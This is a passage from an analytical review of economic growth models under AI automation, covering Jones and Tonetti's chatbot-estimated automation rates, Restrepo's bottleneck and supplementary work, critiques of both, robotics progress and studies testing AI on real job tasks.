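Trammell, as quoted by Nottingham, observes that many people now do narrow versions of work that earlier generations would have called "scribe" or "philosopher" and counted as less than 1 percent of tasks. This growth fits an endless supply of tasks, but it would also be expected with a fixed list, because workers whose tasks are automated move into the remaining ones. The observation therefore shows that a small share of tasks can grow to support a lot of work, but not whether the remaining tasks have a maximum difficulty.

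A better objection is that rearranging old tasks can be difficult. With only 20 atomistic tasks, there are about ten trillion possible sequences of ten steps, and most of them are useless. Under Hernández-Orallo's definition, finding a sequence that works counts towards the difficulty of the whole job. A machine could therefore do each of the 20 tasks perfectly and still be unable to do the job.

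Korinek and Suh could fairly reply that choosing the sequence is also something a brain does, and so belongs on the list. But the list then includes planning a research programme or running a company, as well as recalling a theory or reading a face. Its hardest items are as hard as anything people do, so recombination doesn't support the case for a maximum, which rests entirely on the brain being finite.

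Korinek and colleagues later allowed for new tasks in their 2026 scenarios, which include a "reinstatement ratio", the number of new human tasks that appear for each one automated. They also assume an S-curve for the share of tasks that AI affects, instead of deriving the curve from a distribution of task difficulty. Because they end the scenarios in 2030, they don't have to decide whether the supply of human tasks ever runs out.

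New tasks would matter a good deal in the race with capital. In the Pareto economy, a reinstatement ratio of one half would reduce an automation rate of 20 percent to a net rate of 10 percent, and wages would grow by 16 percent a year instead of collapsing. This calculation assumes that people get the new tasks, but an AI system that has just learned to do the old ones may well be able to do some of the new ones from the start.

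## What does the history of automation imply for the tasks that remain?

Korinek and Suh assume an automation rate for each scenario, and the compute-based models derive one from guesses about how much training the hardest tasks need. Jones and Tonetti instead estimate how quickly machines have taken over the tasks of the US economy since 1950, fit a curve to that record and extend it into the future. They revised their paper several times in 2026, and the fullest version is the draft of 29 March.

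### Dating automation with a chatbot

Statistical agencies publish data on output and on payments to workers and owners of capital, but they don't record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to study the history of each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead.

For each sector, the chatbot first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. The chatbot was told not to leave out work that is now fully mechanised, such as painting the outside of a car. It then judged what percentage of each task machines did at ten-year intervals. The automated share is the equally weighted average over all tasks.

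For the private business sector, which is most of the economy, the shares imply these rates:

| Period | Automated share | Points gained per year | Automation rate (x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1975 | 33% to 55% | 0.9 | 1.6% |
| 1975–2000 | 55% to 72% | 0.7 | 1.9% |
| 2000–2023 | 72% to 81% | 0.4 | 1.7% |

Each year, machines took over a smaller share of all tasks but a nearly constant fraction of the tasks that remained. A Pareto distribution of task difficulty produces this pattern when machines improve at a steady rate. If difficulty were log-uniform, as in *GATE*, steady improvement would have automated the same share of all tasks each year, so the decline would require improvement to have slowed by more than half. The record therefore favours a long tail of difficult tasks, at least over the part of the distribution that machines have already covered.

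The 81 percent differs from the 10 percent of tasks that machines start with in *GATE* because the two models cover different sets of tasks. Jones and Tonetti's list includes everything that people did in 1950 and machines do now. *GATE* covers the tasks that make up today's human work, which are roughly the last 19 percent of Jones and Tonetti's list. The automation rate x is comparable across the two models because it applies only to the remaining tasks.

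The rates in individual decades range from under 1 percent in retail trade to more than 4 percent in software and computers. From 1987 to 2017, the rate averaged 4.2 percent in computer manufacturing and 1.6 percent in retail. In software, it rose substantially over time.

### Growth with the list of tasks frozen

Jones and Tonetti use these rates to explain the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and labour can't account for. This growth averaged 1.2 percent a year in US private business from 1950 to 2023.

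In this model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first and productivity does not jump. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine improves much faster than the worker would have.

To find out how much faster, they start from output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, which grew by 2.3 percent a year. Part of that growth came from workers concentrating on fewer tasks. By the growth limit derived earlier, x/(1 − σ), this part was 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percent a year. That leaves about −0.1 percent for everything else, including any improvement in how well people do a given task. Since productivity as a whole grew by 1.2 percent and capital earned 35 percent of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people:

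1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6.

The 3.6 is a minimum, assuming that the tasks machines take over next are at least as costly in labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's observation that what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines. It is less surprising that people barely improve given that the official statistics already remove the effect of more schooling. Without a computer, today's graduates probably invert matrices about as well as the graduates of 1950 did.

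They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as quickly but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. Because tasks are complements, the third of tasks that machines already did would have become cheaper and taken up less and less of total spending. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, whereas it actually rose to 42 percent. At least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared, because the machines would have been improving at tasks that made up a very small share of the economy.

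The loss is smaller in the other sectors, at 57 percent in motor vehicles, 50 percent in software and retail, 28 percent in agriculture and 20 percent in computers. Except in agriculture, the freeze starts in 1987, so losses have less time to build up. The exercise also holds research fixed, although engineers who couldn't automate new tasks would presumably have worked on something else. It is more a way of dividing up past growth than a description of what could actually have happened.

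### How firm is the 87 percent?

The result moves a lot with the elasticity of substitution, and even more with the automation rate:

| Assumption | Machines' lead over people, points a year | Minimum share of productivity growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (baseline) | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 0.1 | Not reported |

A loss of more than 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen. The March draft leaves the last cell blank for the halved rate, but a lead of 0.1 points, multiplied by capital's share of income, comes to only about 3 percent of productivity growth. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the calculation would no longer show that automation mattered much. It wouldn't show that automation mattered little either, since these figures are lower bounds.

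The result looked more robust in the earlier version. In their slides of 9 January, *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set σ at 0.5 and still found a loss of 45 percent when they halved the automation rates. The bound on machines' lead depends only on the ratio x/(1 − σ), so a high elasticity can make up for a low automation rate. They later lowered σ to 0.3, which was too low to make up for the halved rates.

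So a lot depends on ChatGPT's estimate. Jones and Tonetti call the automation rate a "heroic measurement" in their slides, and their January draft opens with a disclaimer that ChatGPT's estimate is the key "weak link" in the results. They used Google's Gemini as a check and plan to repeat the exercise many times to get margins of error, but the March draft has none.

Asking several chatbots, or the same one a hundred times, wouldn't fix some of the problems. The printed instructions for motor vehicles refer to the fraction of *farms* that have automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agriculture version. That is easy to fix, but deciding how finely to divide the work is harder. Equal weights are correct in the theory because the productivity terms already include differences in importance. However, a list that splits welding into ten tasks and keeps management as one will produce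 a higher automated share than a list that does the reverse, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them.

### The curve behind the remaining tasks

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti need a rule for which tasks fall when. They line tasks up from 0 to 1 in the order in which machines take them over. Let m(i) be how well suited machines are to task i compared with people. As the stock of ideas Q grows, machines gain on people at every task, and firms automate task i once

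Qᶿ × m(i) ≥ r/w,

where r and w are again the costs of capital and labour, and θ measures how much more ideas help machines than people. Progress can therefore push automation forward in two ways, through better machines or through higher wages. For m they choose

m(i) = (1 − i)^µ / (1 + µ₀(1 − i)^µ) + c.

This is a difficulty distribution in another notation. If the difficulty of a task is 1/m(i), the frontier is Qᶿ × w/r. With c at zero, the share of tasks harder than any level D is

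(D − µ₀)^(−1/µ),

which is a Pareto tail. The draft gives µ as 3.46 and µ₀ as 3.93, but its later results for income shares and long-run growth come out only if the two numbers are the other way round. With µ at 3.93, a tenfold advance of the frontier automates about 44 percent of the remaining tasks. Going from 81 to 90 percent automation takes a 12-fold advance, and going from 90 to 99 percent takes another 8,500-fold. At the historical automation rate, those two steps would last 38 and 135 years.

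Jones and Tonetti fit µ and µ₀ to the automated shares and capital's share of income between 1950 and 2023. The constant c, which decides how the curve ends, they simply vary, because nothing in the historical record can fix it. It gives three long-run cases:

- *Some tasks are never automated* (c below zero). The simulations set this remainder at 3 percent. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, as in the earlier example with 5 percent, and labour's share of income rises to 100 percent.
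- *All tasks are automated in finite time* (c above zero). Even the hardest task has a finite difficulty. Once machines reach it, output depends on capital alone, capital takes all income and growth explodes.
- *The human share shrinks towards zero but some task always remains* (c equal to zero). Capital's share settles at 1/(µ(1 − σ)), about 36 percent, close to where it is now. Labour goes on earning nearly two thirds of income for a vanishing fraction of the tasks.

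Growth in the last case could end up steady or explosive. It depends on research.

### How automated research feeds back

In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, the modellers choose how fast the frontier moves. Here, it moves because the economy spends a fixed share of output on research. Research produces ideas that improve machines, so firms automate more tasks. This raises output, which funds more research. Because research uses the same goods as everything else, automating production also automates research.

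The strength of this loop depends on how much new ideas raise productivity and how hard the next ones are to find. In the calibration to private business, 1 percent more ideas makes machines 4.13 percent more productive and people 0.5 percent. The draft sets the figure for people "via introspection". But ideas get harder to find, so when the stock of ideas doubles, the same research budget adds only a quarter as many new ones as before.

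Jones and Tonetti condense all this into one index, F. For the case where the human share shrinks towards zero, it is roughly

F = (improvement of people + x/(1 − σ)) / (growth of GDP),

with all three rates taken at the start of the simulation. If F is below one, growth of income per person eventually settles at F/(1 − F) times population growth. If it is above one, growth explodes even with a constant population.

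For private business, F is 0.95. With population growing at 1 percent a year, income per person would eventually grow by 19 percent a year. Growth would approach that rate extremely slowly because F is so close to one, and the rate is hardly a forecast because it is so sensitive to the automation rate. By the rough formula, F is 0.98 when the automation rate is 1.7 percent and 1.02 when it is 1.8 percent, so raising ChatGPT's estimate by a tenth of a percentage point is enough to make growth explode instead of settling down. If the automation rate were halved and the other inputs stayed the same, income would eventually grow by only 1.3 percent a year.

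### The slow case and the fast case

The March draft has two simulations, both starting in 2020. In the slow one, AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole. Growth rises from 2.0 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are only 13 percent higher than they would have been without any acceleration. The three long-run cases follow indistinguishable paths for the next 75 years, although one ends in infinite income and another in near-stagnation.

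Part of that small acceleration comes from outside the research loop. In the historical data, other influences on productivity, which could include a worsening allocation of resources, lower annual growth by 0.6 percentage points. Jones and Tonetti let this drag fade slowly to zero. Removing all of it would add at least 0.6 points to growth in the long run, which is more than the whole acceleration to 2075, so the loop may contribute rather little in the slow case.

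In the fast simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer sector. Their annual rate of improvement exceeds people's by 9.5 percentage points instead of 3.6. The automation rate starts at about 4 percent, and F is 2.06. Growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. A simple formula for an economy with this F predicts infinite income after only 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 years, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the slower pace to weak links.

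The date 2060 should be read with care, because the simulated economy is already growing by 4.2 percent a year in 2020, which the real one wasn't. The simulation is better read as showing that an explosion comes about four decades after all machines begin to improve like computers, whenever that is.

### Newer figures

The numbers differ between drafts. The newest are in Jones's slides of 1 May 2026, which label the slow case "Continuing the Past" and the fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip.

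| | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow case: income above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Fast case: growth in 2040 | No fast case | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Fast case: income in 2040 as a multiple of trend | No fast case | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Between January and March, Jones and Tonetti lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3, which reduced F in the main simulation from 1.40 to 0.95. As a result, growth no longer explodes in the slow case when some human task always remains. They were still presenting the older results in February, at a Princeton webinar. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of that webinar, reports that explosive growth may come "with a 75-year delay".

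The slow case barely changed from March to May. Growth still starts at 2.0 percent, and the later rates marked on the chart are each a tenth of a point higher. The fast case became much faster. The slides contain no explanation for this. Bayesian Investor, who saw Jones speak and cites the 13 percent figure, gives the elasticity σ as 0.2. That change alone would have slowed growth, so something else must have changed too. Raising the automation rate from 1.7 to 2 percent would be enough to offset the lower elasticity in the slow case.

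Across all versions, the slow case's projections for the next few decades have stayed fairly similar, but its distant future has been an explosion in some and a steady state in others.

### Why Jones extrapolates

Jones makes the broader argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026). Jones accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the era and that machines might one day do every human task, but disputes how quickly this will happen.

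Automation isn't new. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) placed AI in a line that runs from textile looms through steam engines to electric power. If AI is the latest stage of this two-century process, the history of automation is the natural place to look for AI's likely effects.

New technologies have also needed decades to change the economy, because firms must redesign factories and reorganise work around them. In his slides, Jones puts the delay at about 50 years for both electricity and computers, and notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its 2005 contest for them. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans.

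US growth has held steady at about 2 percent a year, and electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet did not lift it above that rate for long. Jones argues that ideas get harder to find, so the economy needs a big new one every so often just to keep growing at the same rate. AI could be the next one. Conversable Economist finds the argument persuasive, expects modest effects for a decade or two, and adds organisational and political change to the possible weak links.

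Jones admitted in the San Francisco talk that a career spent on the 2 percent graph biases him towards pessimism, but he still expects profound change over 25 years, if not necessarily over five. His slides compare the internet's effect between 1990 and 2020 with AI's between 2015 and 2045, and he expects AI's to be much larger. He and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes, with reality likely to fall between them.

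A slow explosion would give governments time to deal with inequality and the dangers of AI. But the essay also warns that weak links may make those dangers arrive sooner, because damaging a single link can be enough to break a chain. An AI superhuman only at software could already help someone break into the financial system or a virology lab.

### Does the past apply to AI?

The argument from slow adoption is the most solid of these, and it also explains part of the gap between this model and the compute-based ones. ChatGPT was estimating what machines actually did in each year, so the 1.7 percent already includes historical delays in adoption, whereas *GATE*'s share measures what AI could do. The two forecasts therefore differ partly because they define "automated" differently, and each could be right under its own definition.

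The history of automation can't fully explain what will happen to the tasks that remain. Coey, writing about the January draft, objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised every part of it. Calibrating the model to 40 or more years of data shows where the old trend leads, but developments in the last three to five years may be reason to change the parameters themselves. For example, AI might make it easier to find and recombine earlier work, which would slow the rate at which new ideas become harder to find.

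That change would matter less than it seems. If doubling the stock of ideas cut the yield of research by a factor of 2.8 instead of 4, F in the slow calibration would rise from 0.95 to 1.14, and growth would eventually explode. But by Jones and Tonetti's rough formula, the explosion would be more than 350 years away. In the coming decades, the automation rate matters far more than the difficulty of research.

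Coey also notes that AI that improves AI has no special role in the model, and suggests adding "digital workers" as a separate input that grows with investment. The March draft, released 18 days later, added the fast case but addressed neither point. Digital workers may need less of a change than Coey implies. In this model a digital worker is capital that is good at a task people now do, so a sudden supply of them would show up as a jump in x. Another of Coey's suggestions, that AI could make people better at their tasks, would change the model more. Capital and labour are perfect substitutes within each task, so a machine either replaces the person or does nothing for them. If AI makes people better at the hardest tasks, those tasks hold back output less even though nobody has automated them.

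Bayesian Investor attacks the extrapolation more directly, arguing that earlier machines each learned or did one thing, and that the trend broke about a decade ago when AI crossed a threshold to systems whose learning carries over from task to task. Jones and Tonetti would have missed this break because their data end between 2017 and 2023. The point about dates is fair, because the figures for software and computers stop in 2017, before chatbots could write useful code. Their own measurements also show the automation rate in software rising before then, a small hint that a sector's past average can be a poor guide to its future.

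The fast case is meant to cover a break of this kind, but Bayesian Investor finds it too slow as well, expecting growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with Jones's 13 percent. With σ between 0.2 and 0.3, the growth limit implies that 30 percent growth requires an automation rate of 21 to 24 percent a year, which is at least 12 times the historical rate and about five times the rate at which the fast case begins. It is also close to the 22 percent that *GATE* implies when AI can do 30 percent of tasks and effective compute grows tenfold a year.

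Jones and Tonetti's "break with the past" is a mild one. They assume that the rest of the economy catches up with the fastest sector in their sample. No sector in that sample has ever had a technology that could learn most of its remaining tasks at once, so a fast case drawn from the sample can't represent such a technology. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts their work with a newer model, by Davidson and others, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks as long as automation spreads fast enough.

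That doesn't make 20 percent a year likely. Bayesian Investor reaches that rate by assuming that robots will do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, with ordinary hardware engineering as the main obstacle. The evidence is mostly about cognitive tasks, especially METR's chart of the length of task that AI can complete, plus a claim that the pattern carries over to physical tasks. If the pattern doesn't carry over, x could be very high for desk work for a few years and then drop back to roughly its historical rate, as happens when there are many easy tasks and a long tail of hard ones. At 2 percent a year, people would still be doing two thirds of today's human tasks in 2045.

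## Does growth have to wait for every remaining task?

Hard tasks that remain unautomated delay growth only if the economy needs ever more of them. Jones and Tonetti assume that it does, so in their simulation where people always keep 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks which kinds of work growth depends on and what happens to the rest.

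### Bottleneck and supplementary work

In Restrepo's model, people or computers can do any type of work. The amount done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is the compute devoted to that work, and α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of what a person does. If α is infinite, no amount of compute will do the job. For physical work, Q stands for a bundle of compute and energy.

Work is a *bottleneck* if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work or its marginal product (the extra output from one more unit of it) also does. Work is *supplementary* if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Restrepo's examples of likely bottlenecks include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work might include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support, judging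 court cases and academic economics.

A task can be a bottleneck in this sense without being a weak link. In the production function that Jones and Tonetti use, a task's marginal product is (Y/X) raised to the power 1/σ. If X, the amount of the task done, stays fixed while output Y keeps growing, the marginal product rises without limit at any finite σ. Every task therefore counts as a bottleneck, even when σ is 2. In that case the task becomes extremely expensive, but output can grow indefinitely without any more of it. Work is supplementary only if its price eventually stops rising, however rich the economy gets.

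### Why firms automate even very costly bottlenecks

Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every type of work, which is his definition of AGI, and that compute grows without bound. He puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and cites an estimate that it could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run.

Together, these assumptions imply that computers eventually do all bottleneck work. If people alone did some of this work, its price would keep rising as everything else became abundant. The price would eventually exceed the cost of the compute needed to do the work, however high that cost was, and firms would switch some compute to it.

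Machines take over a compute-heavy task sooner when tasks are stronger complements. Suppose one task needs c times as much compute as the others, and people keep doing it at its original level. In Jones and Tonetti's production function, machines start on it once the amount of every other task has grown by a factor of c^σ, where a lower σ means stronger complementarity. If c is 100 million, the others have to grow 10,000-fold when σ is 0.5, but only 250-fold when σ is 0.3. With a lower σ, a shortfall in one task reduces output more, so an expensive machine for that task becomes worth buying sooner.

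Once computers do all the bottleneck work, output is

Y = A × (Q + H) + N.

Here Q is the economy's total compute, A is the output per unit of compute, H is the compute needed to replicate the people who still do bottleneck work, and N is the bounded contribution of people whose best work is supplementary. Since only Q keeps growing, output grows at the same rate as compute.

People who compete with computers earn the value of the compute they save, so their wages stop growing and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Supplementary workers earn less than the cost of replacing them, because firms would otherwise replace them. Restrepo shows that total wages are higher than in an economy with no AI, because a group of workers could withdraw and produce without it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that this doesn't show wages would be higher than in today's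 partly automated economy. The argument also fails if workers who withdrew would have to compete with AI for land or energy.

If AI also does research, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 2 and compute growing by 20 percent a year, output grows by 30 percent. Restrepo concludes that AGI need not make growth explode. But he sets the growth of compute in advance. If a richer economy bought more compute, as in Davidson's model, compute would grow faster and faster too. Thompson and colleagues urge future modellers to include this link between output and compute.

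### Three versions of the last 5 percent

The kind of work that remains matters a lot. In a small example, machines do 95 percent of an economy's tasks and people do the other 5 percent. Before automation, output was 1 and all tasks were equally important. Displaced workers stay idle. If all tasks were equally easy for machines, one unit of machine capacity would be enough to do every task at its original level.

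In the first column of results, the remaining tasks are essential and only people can do them, with σ at 0.5. In the next column, machines can also do these tasks, but need 100 times as much capacity as for other tasks. In the last column, consumers can do without these tasks, so the services people provide add their original value of 0.05 to the value of everything else.

| Machine capacity | Essential, people only | Essential, costly machine substitute | Consumers can do without |
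|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 17 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 478 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 4,760 | 10,000 |

If only people can do the essential tasks, which are a twentieth of the total, output never exceeds 20, or 400 if displaced workers can move to those tasks. If machines can also do them at a hundredfold handicap, output is about half what it would be without the handicap, but it grows just as fast in the long run.

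The costly-substitute column also follows Restrepo's formula, with A at 0.48 and human work worth 5 units of capacity. Wages for the people doing the last tasks rise to 48 times the original level and stay there. These workers' share of output falls from a third at a capacity of 10 to 0.05 percent at 10,000.

An economy can also move from one column to another. If nobody knows how to automate the last tasks until capacity reaches 1,000, output stays below 20 and then jumps to 478 when someone finds a way. Restrepo calls this an algorithm-binding transition, and it can cause sudden losses for workers whose tasks become automatable. In a compute-binding transition, the algorithms already exist and firms wait for cheaper compute. His model guarantees only in this second case that each group of workers loses its tasks in order of computing cost, as a frontier moving across a difficulty distribution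 would imply.

Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, in which employing people stays cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halve every year.

### The reply from Moravec's paradox

Restrepo's α already varies from task to task, so the model allows for physical work that requires a lot of compute, although Bara presents this as a departure from uniform requirements. Bara's argument departs from the model by assuming either that compute stops growing or that α is infinite for some essential physical task, and these two assumptions have quite different consequences.

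If compute levels off and every task takes a finite amount of compute to automate, people keep doing part of an essential task whenever replacing them all would take more compute than exists. They keep that work because compute is scarce, not because they have a permanent advantage. Growth also ends in this case, unless productivity rises for some other reason, because neither compute nor labour is expanding.

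Bara finds that labour keeps a constant share of income if compute grows forever but machines can never do one essential physical task. He sets σ between cognitive and physical work to one, so labour's share equals the weight of physical work in production. Output still grows by 10 percent a year when that weight is one half and compute grows by 20 percent a year, even if people never get better at the physical work. Growth would fade only if σ were below one. Bara's result is a reply to Restrepo about wages, but it gives little support to the idea that growth must wait for the last task.

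In his numerical example, every task requires a finite amount of compute. One unit of physical work needs ten million times as much compute as one unit of cognitive work, and compute grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines can take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. But in the estimates he cites, the compute needed for reasoning and for robot control differs by two to seven orders of magnitude, and the example uses seven. If the difference were two, machines could take over the physical work after 35 years.

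The example also seems to mix up its units. Bara gives the world's AI capacity as 10²² operations per second, then enters 10²² operations per *year*. Correcting only that would reduce the 92 years to about six. But his workforce is just 500,000 people, and a realistic one would push the date back again, so the 92 years shouldn't be read as a forecast.

Bara's only justification for assuming that physical work would take infinite compute to automate is a mention of physical limits, "e.g., energy or real-time constraints in robotics". People already work within such limits, and his own figures for robot control, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, are large but finite. He acknowledges that if the compute required is finite and available compute keeps growing, machines eventually do the physical work too. The evidence he cites supports at most a long delay before that happens.

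### Obstacles that more compute doesn't remove

The case for an infinite cost is stronger for work where the person is part of the product. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since human struggle and achievement make sport worth watching. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but people still follow human tournaments.

Restrepo expects that enough compute will make up for most such preferences. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless AI that matched the best therapists in the world, or would keep a sick child from a better diagnosis because it lacked "the human touch". His argument seems persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but it is weaker for sport, where audiences aren't paying to see a machine perform better.

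The law can also slow growth. Suppose every new building needs a human inspector's signature. AI might design buildings in seconds and robots might put them up in days, but construction still couldn't go faster than the inspectors. The signature may take little skill, and a legislature could quickly abolish the requirement, but a bigger training run wouldn't remove it. Korinek and Suh's jobs reserved for people are obstacles of this kind.

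Trust depends on a record of results, which takes time to build. A hospital would need about 30,000 cases in a row without a serious mistake to show with 95 percent confidence that a machine makes one in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. A more capable AI may deserve trust sooner, but someone still has to run the cases to show that it does.

All this makes a single scale of difficulty misleading. If a modeller fits the distribution to adoption data, a task that is banned by law looks very hard, and the model predicts that AI will automate it at some level of compute. But the ban could end next year or outlast every technical obstacle. Physical work also requires robotic hands, sensors, batteries and the factories to make them.

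Some of these obstacles may not matter for growth. Thompson and colleagues point out that AI only has to do some set of tasks sufficient for output to grow without limit, not every task. If human sport and hospitality are supplementary, an economy can leave them to people forever and still grow as fast as its compute does.

But it is hard to know in advance which work is supplementary. Restrepo's production function includes consumers' tastes as well as technology, and tastes change with income. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on services such as healthcare, education and entertainment. If they also insist on human teachers and nurses, the rising price of that work could make it a bottleneck, even though machines could do it. We can't settle the question from today's spending, because nobody has yet been rich enough to show what people want when everything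 else is nearly free.

### How quickly are robots taking on physical work?

Most of Restrepo's likely bottlenecks involve physical work, including growing food, building homes and delivering goods. So progress in robotics probably matters more for growth than whether people accept robot waiters or AI judges.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed the best robots available in February 2026 on 14 tasks. It covered only robots that act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots.

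| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse, underwater inspection |
| Pilot projects | Delivering food, carrying people through large buildings |
| Working in the lab | Sorting parcels, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
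| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture, cooking simple meals |

The ranking depends heavily on how much error the surroundings allow. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. Warehouse robots succeed more than 99 percent of the time, partly because companies can design warehouses around them. Robots usually take three to ten times as long as a person, but speed is less of a problem because they can work 20 hours a day. Rivière and Denain say the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without more training.

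Transfer then improved considerably within months. In February, Rivière and Denain had seen no sign that Figure's humanoid robots could tidy rooms they hadn't trained in. In September, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes, where robots were asked to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). To pass the living-room test, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

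Without pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, the model succeeded in only 9 percent of trials. Figure kept the architecture and the training on the three chores the same, so the improvement came from the pretraining, which requires both compute and recordings of people doing things.

A success rate of 56 percent is still too low for a robot to be useful for housework. If success on each chore is independent, a robot given three chores would finish all of them only 18 percent of the time. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could clean and fold laundry with more than 90 percent reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the rival company 1X is already taking orders for a home robot at that price, but that owners can schedule a person to supervise it remotely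 for harder jobs.

Factories are easier because the work repeats. At a BMW plant in 2025, one of Figure's earlier robots moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, with extra safety barriers around it. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that robots from the company Aitu separate pieces of fabric in Chinese clothing factories with 97 percent success, though only for one product category and type of fabric. Aitu estimates a robot could pay for itself in 18 months. Its general manager says humanoids can handle individual steps well but can't yet run a whole production process without people.

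Even a robot that could do any physical job would have to be manufactured in huge numbers. The International Federation of Robotics reports in its *Press Releases* (2026) that the world had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier. That growth gives an idea of how quickly the industry has been expanding, but it is little evidence of the automation rate x, because most of these robots repeat fixed routines and new ones mainly add machines to tasks that are already automated. Factories worldwide have 152 robots per 10,000 employees, compared with 1,066 in South Korea. If the number of robots keeps growing by 9 percent a year and employment stays constant, the world will take about 23 years to reach South Korea's level.

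Sales of professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses and hospitals, are growing faster. They rose 24 percent in 2025, to almost 250,000 units. Nearly half were for transport and logistics, where robots mostly have to navigate rather than handle objects.

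## What do tests of AI on real work reveal about the distribution?

Figure's home trials measured success on three chores. A growth modeller would need similar results for the whole economy to replace an assumed difficulty distribution with a measured one, and nobody has produced them. Researchers have tested AI on parts of the distribution, mostly in office work, and their results range from parity with human experts to no finished tasks.

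### What a full measurement would take

Because f = Φ(I), each AI model gives one point on the curve. The model's capability sets the point's position along the difficulty scale, and the share of tasks it can do sets the height. To trace the curve, a researcher would test a series of models, from weak to strong, on the same representative sample of the economy's tasks, with each task weighted by its economic value. The researcher would also need a separate measure of each model's capability, such as effective compute, to tell whether a rapid rise in the share came from fast progress in AI or from many tasks being of similar difficulty.

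Learning about the tail would also take a large sample. On average, a random sample of 240 tasks contains 2.4 tasks from the hardest 1 percent, and about one in eleven such samples contains none.

### Ratings of exposure

The studies with the widest coverage are exposure studies, which don't test AI. People or language models read descriptions of tasks or occupations and rate how far AI could help with the work or take it over. Penn Wharton's figure of 40 percent of labour income is an exposure estimate.

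These ratings describe a single imagined state of AI, so they can rank occupations but don't show how many more tasks machines could do if AI became ten times more capable. Modellers still have to assume the shape of the distribution. Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, used exposure scores for 97 Australian occupations to set the general size of AI's benefits in each occupation, but had to choose how unevenly those benefits fall across tasks. In their main simulation, GDP rises by 29.8 percent over roughly two decades. AI automates 9 percent of the tasks people do and assists with another 47 percent.

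Moving from a thin-tailed distribution of benefits to a fat-tailed one roughly doubles the GDP gain. This tail consists of tasks where AI is exceptionally productive, and is at the opposite end from the one that delays growth. Still, the choice between a thin and a fat tail affected the results more than the usual elasticities of substitution did, and the exposure scores were little help in making that choice.

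### Success and task length

Eloundou and others had language models judge which tasks AI might help with. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had AI attempt the tasks, and their study comes closest to a full measurement. They took 6,648 tasks from O*NET, wrote up to two examples of each, and gave every example to five of 41 language models. Workers experienced in the job rated each response from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see it. A 7 means the response is good enough to use without edits, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's. Across all models and tasks, 60 percent of responses scored at least 7, and 27 percent scored 9.

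Success depended little on the length of the task. The fitted success rate was 68 percent for tasks that take a person ten minutes and 57 percent for tasks that take ten hours. In about half of the occupational groups, length had no statistically significant effect.

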